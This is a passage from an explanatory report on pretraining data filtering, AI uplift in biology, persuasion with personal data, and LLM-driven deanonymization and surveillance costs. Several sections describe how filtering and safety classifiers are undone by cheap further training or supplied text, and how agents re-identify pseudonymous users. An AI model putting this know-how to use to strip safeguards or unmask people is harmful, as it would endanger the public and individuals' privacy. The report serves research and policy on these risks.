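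The team then trained the models on the hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the filtered models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of compute.

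O'Brien's team accept that this isn't much training. They think getting suitable data would be harder, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, someone trying to restore the lost knowledge would be limited mainly by data, since the compute costs almost nothing. The difficulty of getting data depends on the subject. The WMDP papers were already published, so much of the work was choosing them and writing questions. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble, though nobody knows how much of that material a model would need.

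Supplying the information while the model was in use was even easier. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they lacked only the facts and could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against further training and supplied text together.

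Whether this matters depends on where the information comes from. As O'Brien's team note, a person who can find a paper with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. The model would add more if the person had a confidential document they couldn't understand.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. Persuasion may be more like these tendencies, because people argue, flatter and bargain in all kinds of writing.

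### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic described a similar experiment the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced it with other text, so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples, and trained a model on each.

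Chen's team reports a 33% reduction in harmful capability, but the absolute change was small. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the model's lead over chance (25%) by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model barely knew the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knew it well. The team left the effects of further training and of information supplied during use for later work.

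The researchers' trouble with classifiers may be the more useful result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on artificial examples but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples.

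Developers may have run bigger tests in private. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who helped supervise Deep Ignorance, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, though OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model.

### Larger models lose more

In the experiments so far, filtering has hurt larger models' performance more than smaller ones', even though larger models learn more from each example and might be expected to make up for missing data.

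Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. When they removed only the words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/30 of the compute. The models trained without the medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams, and in conversation one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

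The same paper uses GPT-2 to show why small amounts of data left after filtering matter. When OpenAI trained the model in 2019, it kept only English pages, but some of those pages contained a sentence or two of French. Users could still get basic French out of the model.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing what a model has learned to its training data, found a similar concentration in biology. It trained a filtered Deep Ignorance model on a mixture of mostly hazardous-biology papers and estimated how much each token contributed. Removing tokens according to these estimates reduced the model's biology performance about 21 times as much as removing tokens at random.

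In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 5 billion parameters and to virology, computer security and nuclear physics. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with model size. They guess that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while large models have already learned that and use the specialist text to learn the subject itself.

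One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether data is the limit, because it left about half of the specialist text in. They labelled only half of the training data by subject, so a filter could catch specialist text only in that half. The filtered models then predicted text on the filtered subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. Losing half of the specialist text therefore set the models back by only about 15%. This suggests that a developer who already has a reasonable amount of text on a subject gains much less from doubling it than from getting the first batch. It also means that a filter has to catch nearly all of the text on a subject to be effective.

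These experiments measure how well a model predicts specialist text, which is a weak measure of danger in computer security. A model trained without security papers may still have been trained on a lot of code, and it can practise attacks in an RL environment that checks whether they worked. Removing the papers might therefore do little to stop it from learning to attack computer systems.

Roland's team mainly wanted to avoid training a separate model for each kind of user. In their method, a network learns each sensitive subject in a separate small module, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep for, say, a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used the method in any of its production models. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so mixed with ordinary science that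 neither filtering nor separate modules can isolate it.

All of these experiments removed technical text. Developers sometimes also remove personal data to protect privacy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal details from all of one model's pretraining data. Comparing that model with a second one trained with those details left in would show whether they contribute to any dangerous ability.

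### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from a wide range of organisms, and ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained on proteins. They learn which sequences occur in nature, much as a language model learns which sentences people write. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to design new proteins.

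Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. EvolutionaryScale left out a large set of viral proteins when training ESM3-open, the version that anyone can download. Both worried that someone might use the models to help design a pathogen. A developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and users can easily remove safeguards added after training, so leaving out the data was one of the few protections available.

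As intended, the exclusion made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but left it nearly as good with other proteins. There was no comparison with an unfiltered version of Evo 2, because nobody had trained one.

Maiwald and colleagues systematically compared protein models trained with different sets of viral proteins removed. They used an older design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the data lowered performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, as it had been for language models. Further training on the excluded material restored almost all the lost performance, and in Evo 2 it improved some abilities that the developers had hoped to prevent.

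Most of the loss was in the virus family that the unfiltered model predicted best. Each model was trained only once, so the differences between model sizes are less certain. Predicting a protein's behaviour is also several steps away from causing harm, and Maiwald's team know of no test that relates prediction accuracy to the ability to cause harm.

### What a better learner could infer

These results are perhaps unsurprising, since we would expect a model to do poorly on a subject it has never encountered. The dispute between data and algorithms depends on whether a better learning algorithm could work out the missing material from the data that remains.

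As the unfiltered protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions for viral mutations improved a good deal. The filtered models improved about 36% as much, even though they were trained without viral proteins, so they must have been applying what they learned from other proteins. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%, but it suggests that larger models can recover some of the missing knowledge.

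These models differed in size but used the same learning method. A better method might infer more from the remaining data, and no removal experiment can rule that out, because each one tests only the learner that the researchers used. There is also a limit to what any method can infer. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, so much about them is predictable in principle. An experimental result that depends on an accident of evolution may not be predictable, and an AI would then need the data or a laboratory.

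In an online post, O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models become more capable. He worries mainly that people will supply the missing data, through further training or in the prompt. Models that are better at inferring what was removed would make the problem worse, because people would not need to supply it.

### Grading biological data by hazard

Since developers can't rely on filtering their own training data, some researchers want to control access to hazardous data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Doni Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels for pathogen data, similar to the biosafety levels used in laboratories, based on how much the data would help an AI acquire dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open, and higher levels would have stricter rules on who could use the data and how.

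The protein experiments offer some support for narrow controls of this kind. In 650-million-parameter models, Maiwald's team compared removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans with removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter removed 42 times as many entries but had only about 1.6 times the effect. The damage also stayed mostly within the removed families, so the models learned little about one family of viruses from another. A rule covering a small part of the data might therefore achieve much of what a blanket ban would.

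The strongest objection from open science is that the same data also protects people. In January 2020, researchers put the genome of the new coronavirus online, and companies began designing vaccines within days. A permit system could slow that work in the next outbreak. It could also favour rich, well-known institutions over a small laboratory in the country where the outbreak starts, even if that laboratory collected the samples. Someone would have to decide which results are dangerous, and a published list of the most dangerous data might itself help an attacker.

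Much of the material is also already public. Maiwald's team note that this includes most of the data relevant to protein models, and nobody can recall the copies. This objection seems decisive for old sequences. It is weaker for data that doesn't exist yet, such as future measurements of how a pathogen behaves, because the people who produce it can decide how to share it before anyone else has a copy. Controls could do the most for this new data, if an emergency exception can be made to work quickly.

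### When practical skill is the limit

All the tests so far are of models, but someone using one to make a biological weapon would also have to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help with that work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Seventy-six, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. All participants received four hours of training in how to use language models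 but none in how to do the biology, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong's team had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with language models also tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

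These results are hard to explain if knowledge was the main thing the novices lacked. The models did very well on written biology tests, and some outscored experts. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description, and a novice may not notice when a written answer is wrong. Novices who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for such a link.

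The models' errors were also an obstacle, alongside people's lack of practical skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could have helped there even if no one's practical skills had improved.

The trial also makes the filtering results harder to interpret. Deep Ignorance lowered a model's score on factual questions about biology, but if a lack of facts was not what held these novices back, a lower score might not have made much difference to them. It could matter more to trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and may be missing only a few facts, but Hong's team did not test any.

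The trial also tested only models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 six weeks into the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later, and developers have since released several stronger generations. A current model that could watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened might supply some of the skill that these participants lacked. In the trial, 40% of the participants with language models never showed them a picture.

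## Experiments that give a model personal data about its audience

If personal records help an AI influence people, a model should change people's minds more when it has information about them. To test this, researchers give a model profiles of some participants but not others, and measure everyone's opinions before and after the model tries to persuade them.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. It recruited 900 people in the United States and held 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.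 Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Compared with people who debated an uninformed human, people who debated GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, the odds of GPT-4 being the more persuasive would be 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which is a probability of 1.812/2.812, so GPT-4 with the facts would be more persuasive than the human about 64% of the time, leaving out ties.

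That comparison changes two things at once, replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding the facts. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.812/1.219) gives the effect of the facts alone, about 49% higher odds.

The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the original analysis contained a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. They now write that the comparison can't conclusively establish that the personal information helped GPT-4. The best estimate is still a large benefit, but the trial, with 150 debates per group, was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

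The 81.2% is the gain over a human opponent, but some later work treats it as the effect of personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without such data, and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

Human debaters who received the six facts did no better than those who didn't. They had to read the facts and work out how to use them during a timed debate, so the result may be weak evidence of what a human with time to prepare could do.

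### Tailored messages

Trials of written messages have also produced conflicting results. An early version of the same paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reviewed three of these trials and found no clear pattern.

In the largest experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Some messages used the reader's demographic details and politics, and others didn't. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the others by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages had more influence when ChatGPT matched them to readers' personality traits, values or political ideology. They ran seven smaller experiments with 1,788 people in total. Almog Simchon and colleagues found that political adverts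 rewritten to suit the reader's personality were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measure different outcomes. Matz's team measured how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they would pay or donate. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their outcomes included attitude change, intentions, compliance and ratings of the message itself.

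Changing people's opinions may also not change what they do. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people interacted with an AI assistant in a fictional situation they had no prior opinions about. The assistant either framed its message around their interests and background or didn't, and was either warm or not. The cues that changed how much it persuaded people had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it.

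### Personal data compared with training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a much larger set of experiments. 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

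Hackenburg's team supplied personal data in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with the same information plus nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party.
- They gave all this information to a reward model, a second model that scores several possible replies and picks the one it expects to be most persuasive.

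Without personal data, the models moved opinions by 8.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the models only about 5% more persuasive. None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

In the same experiments, the researchers also tested changes to the model or its instructions. Each gain in the table adds to an effect of roughly 7 to 11 points.

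| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the listener, all methods pooled | 0.43 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to leading commercial models | 0.63 |
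| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

On these figures, someone who wants a more persuasive model would do better to change one line of its instructions than to collect a profile of every listener. A reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this kind of training could help people with little computing power build persuasive models.

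The comparison favours training less than it first appears to. In the leading commercial models, the reward model added 0.63 points, not much more than 0.43. The largest gain, 3.50 points between the two versions of GPT-4o, came from changes that OpenAI made and outsiders can't inspect. Those changes might include better training data as well as better methods, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole gain to algorithms in the narrow sense.

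The reward model also needed data. Hackenburg's team trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. It learned what tends to persuade people in general, and it then worked on people who weren't in its training data. A company's chat logs could therefore be more useful for teaching a model to persuade than as a source of information about individual users. Ordinary logs don't include opinion ratings, so the company would need another measure of success, such as whether the user bought something.

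The UK AI Security Institute, which supported this research, treats such data as sensitive. It doesn't allow researchers to share most transcripts from its persuasion experiments, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasive models.

### How both results can be right

Salvi's estimate looks far larger than Hackenburg's, but a rough conversion shows that the two are compatible. Suppose that people who start with the same opinion end up about 15 points apart on the 0–100 scale, measured as a standard deviation. This figure is an assumption. A gain of 0.43 points is then about 0.03 standard deviations, and a standard formula converts it to an odds ratio:

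exp(π/√3 × 0.43/15) ≈ 1.05

That is about 5% higher odds, which is inside Salvi's corrected interval of 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a small gain is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 0.43² ≈ 19,000

Salvi's team ran 150 debates in each group. A trial that small can detect only large effects, so its estimate could be several times too high or too low.

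The facts may also have helped more in Salvi's debates than in Hackenburg's conversations. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. They found no meaningful difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the facts, and suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

Models in the larger study had more space to argue. When told to argue with evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A model that makes that many claims may happen to make one that suits its listener, without knowing anything about them. If so, personal data and a large number of claims can substitute for each other, and a profile matters most when the message must be short, as in an advert or a text message. Researchers could test this by varying both message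 length and the model's access to a profile in the same trial.

Conversation also provides personal data. In the larger study, participants could explain what they thought, so their messages soon gave even a model with no profile some information about them. Salvi's participants had to defend a randomly assigned side, so their messages were a less reliable guide to their own views.

### Beating experts without a profile

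A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Its description of the method doesn't mention giving the models any personal data. In the three experiments on political opinions, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information.

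The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

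The models' main advantage was the amount of information they could produce. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

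This is strong evidence that an AI doesn't need stored personal records to persuade strangers better than skilled humans can. It doesn't show whether records would help further, because none of the models had them. The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners. Hackenburg's team note that many persuasive messages in real life come from friends and doctors, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts.

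The models' effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered a follow-up survey. An effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A persuader who wants a lasting change may therefore have to talk to the person repeatedly, which would also provide more chances to learn about them.

### The cost to accuracy

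Methods that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments. The system's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the researchers told the model to argue with facts and evidence, and 78% when they gave it other instructions. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

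The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data. This combination would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average combination.

False claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When told to use made-up information, a large Llama model said more false things but was no more persuasive. The errors more likely arise because a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones. In principle, a developer could remove many of the errors and keep most of the persuasive power.

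The errors would do a dishonest persuader little harm, at least in a single conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. The errors are riskier for an honest campaign or company, because journalists and rivals can check its model's claims. Someone who talks to the same assistant for years might also notice its mistakes and stop trusting it, but these trials were too short to test this.

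Models can produce persuasive false claims without personal data, so limiting access to that data would do little to prevent them. Rules about how developers train and instruct their models would address the problem more directly.

### Assistants that remember

The main worry about personal data is about systems that know far more about someone than their age and politics. Researchers have begun to study assistants with memory. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model remembered nothing between sessions, and for another, it received summaries of earlier conversations. For a third group, it received a profile based on a survey about the participant's personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. The survey took a median of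 26 minutes.

Participants whose model had a memory or a profile rated it as much more personalised, but they felt no closer to it. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this is only weak evidence because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many other comparisons.

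After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice than people in the group without personalisation. The memory group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. Akbulut's team suggest that the difference may come from the instructions on how to personalise, which only these two groups' models received. By the end, the gap had narrowed considerably.

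The trial is weak evidence about persuasion because the models gave advice rather than arguing for a position. The team also designed it to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations. Personal data probably added about a tenth of that in Hackenburg's larger study, and this trial would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

Memory may matter more for how much people reveal. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose in every group, but fastest in the memory group. If this continued for months, an assistant with memory would build up a detailed record of its user even if the company started with none.

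Other researchers are designing systems that use memory to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes a method that keeps notes on a persona (a character profile) across years of conversations. The notes cover what was said, the persona's trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and what the persona conceded. The system retrieves the relevant notes before each reply, so the model doesn't need retraining. Someone could build this with existing models, but success with personas wouldn't show how much the system would change a real person's opinions.

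### What nobody has tested

None of these trials gave a model the kind of records that companies already hold:

| | Personal information supplied | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | six demographic facts | ten minutes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | the listener's opinion, their reason for it and up to nine facts | nine minutes on average |
| Akbulut and colleagues | a 26-minute survey, or summaries of up to four conversations | five days |
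| An email provider's records | everything a user has sent and received | years |

The trials also tested a narrow use of personal data, by measuring whether it helped a model choose better words for someone who had already agreed to take part. A campaign could also use records to decide whom to contact and when, such as people who have just lost their jobs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Random assignment removes any benefit from choosing the audience, because the researchers decide who talks to which model.

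Most of the trials also concerned opinions on public questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Little in a person's inbox is relevant to such questions, so it isn't surprising that a profile adds little. The 0.43-point estimate shouldn't be applied to fraud or blackmail, which depend on particular facts about the victim.

Researchers could run a better test with volunteers who agree to share their emails. One group would talk to a model with no emails, another to a model with the participant's own emails, and a third to a model with a stranger's emails. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any benefit came from the personal facts or from the extra text and instructions. The tasks could include harmless simulated fraud as well as political arguments, and the contact could last for months.

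Such a trial would be hard to run. The volunteers would know that the model might be using their records, which could make them warier, and their inboxes would contain messages from people who hadn't agreed to take part. Companies whose assistants already read users' email could run part of the trial more easily. With users' consent, they could switch that access on and off at random and compare how often users follow the assistant's suggestions with and without it.

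## Re-identification and surveillance with records that already exist

Surveillance relies much more on stored records than persuasion does, since a persuader can learn a good deal about a listener during the conversation. Companies and governments collected many of these records long before language models existed. A better model can work out what the records imply about a person and connect those that carry different names or no name, even though it adds no new records.

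### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single someone out. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, date of birth and gender could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time could identify 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. But these methods needed data in neat tables. A forum post complaining about a particular tram line might reveal the writer's city, but a person had to read the post to work that out.

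*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could do this reading by asking several of them to infer personal traits from comments on real Reddit profiles. The test covered 520 profiles and eight traits (age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income), according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The best models had the right answer among their top three guesses about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast. The models could still infer traits after software had removed personal details from the comments.

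People had worked out the correct answers by hand, so the test covered only traits that a human reader could find. It measured how much labour a model saves and couldn't show whether a model notices things that people miss. Inferring someone's traits also may not be enough to identify them. If a model infers that someone is a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds, there may still be hundreds of candidates.

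### Linking pseudonyms to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then tested whether models could find the person. They measured recall, the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by guessing less often, which lowers its recall.

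Their first test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The team removed names, links and other direct identifiers from its information about each user, then gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team did not publish the agent or its instructions, and it avoided identifying Hacker News or Reddit users who were actually anonymous.

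A smaller test used interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the team judged nine of the names to be right, though the team had no confirmed identities to check them against.

Lermen and colleagues then compared methods by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix one and uses 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

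| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for profiles with similar meaning | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, followed by a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The Netflix method was designed for film ratings, so this comparison may be unfair to it. Another test therefore used 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community. A language model extracted the titles, ratings and dates from their posts, and both methods used this data. At 99% precision, the older method found none of the users and the reasoning model found 2.8%. The share is small, but about half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places.

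The film test separates the effects of data and algorithms better than most evidence on this question. Only the newer method could match people at high precision using the same film reviews. More reviews also raised recall when the method stayed the same, from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for users with ten or more, at 90% precision. Using more compute to let the model reason for longer raised overall recall from 5.2% to 8.5%.

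### Searching a whole population

In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% with 100 million candidates, over a thousand times more than they tested.

Real targets would also be harder to find. Someone who puts a LinkedIn link on their profile isn't trying to hide, and probably reveals more in their posts than someone who is. The team accepts that its recall figures may be too high for this reason. It argues that precision should be similar for ordinary users, because there is no reason for a careful system to make more wrong guesses about them.

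That argument is weaker when most of the people in a search have no match. Suppose an agency searches for the owners of 10,000 accounts and only one of them is in its database. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision. That would require a false match rate of about one in a million among people who aren't in the database. But the experiment included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no false matches among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.06% (the standard 95% upper bound). At that rate, the agency would get about six wrong names per search and would find the right person less than one time in ten.

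So the experiments are good evidence that a model can identify a particular person who has left enough clues. They are much weaker evidence that an agency could unmask a whole population without accusing many innocent people, though an agency willing to accept those errors may try anyway.

Hiding one's writing style would probably not help much, because the method in Lermen's study relied mainly on what people said, such as where they had worked. A commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 forum post, reported that the journalist Kelsey Piper had found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably recognise her unpublished writing. Another commenter suggested asking a model to rewrite one's posts in its own style, but a paraphrase would still contain details such as past workplaces.

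Model developers could refuse such requests, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts, which would restrict the data instead of the model.

### What it costs to read everyone's records

Suppose a government holds 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, of records about each person. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 500 hours to read one person's file. Reading the files of 100 million people would take 25 million people working full-time for a year.

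If a model charges $2 per million tokens, it can read one file for $20 and all 100 million for $2 billion. A tenfold fall in price changes who can afford this:

| Price per million tokens | One person | A city of 8 million | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | $160 million | $2 billion |
| $0.20 | $2 | $16 million | $200 million |

The $2 is an illustrative round number, but a plausible one. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 and $0.05 for the smallest version, though a weaker model would miss more. The model's answers cost extra, but a short report on each person would add little.

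US intelligence agencies together spend more than $100 billion a year, so they could afford $2 billion. Many smaller countries could not, but they might be able to afford $200 million, and a large police force could probably find $16 million to read the files of its whole city. The fall from $20 to $2 makes no difference to a blackmailer or stalker interested in one person, because the usual obstacle is getting the file.

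The total cost depends as much on the size of each person's file as on the price per token. The five years of sent email described earlier come to about 240,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading that much for each of 100 million people would cost $48 million, and camera footage would cost far more.

An agency could also save money by reading in two stages. A cheap model at $0.10 per million tokens could read everything for $100 million, and the $2 model could reread the most suspicious 1% of files for another $20 million. That would cut the bill from $2 billion to $120 million, though the agency would miss anyone the cheap model failed to flag.

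*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that costs like these have shaped what people regard as a reasonable search. When a murder happens in Los Angeles, detectives don't examine the phone records of everyone in the city, partly because it would waste an enormous amount of time. If a model could do it for pennies per person, a police force might want to search a hundred times as many records. Police would still need a warrant for some records, but high costs would no longer protect people from searches of the rest.

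### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

US government agencies can buy some personal records instead of getting a warrant for them. This practice became part of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted all of these uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

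Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the first exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He said the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record might be harmless on its own, but a powerful AI could automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do this for huge numbers of people. He thought this was legal only because the law had not kept up with AI. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

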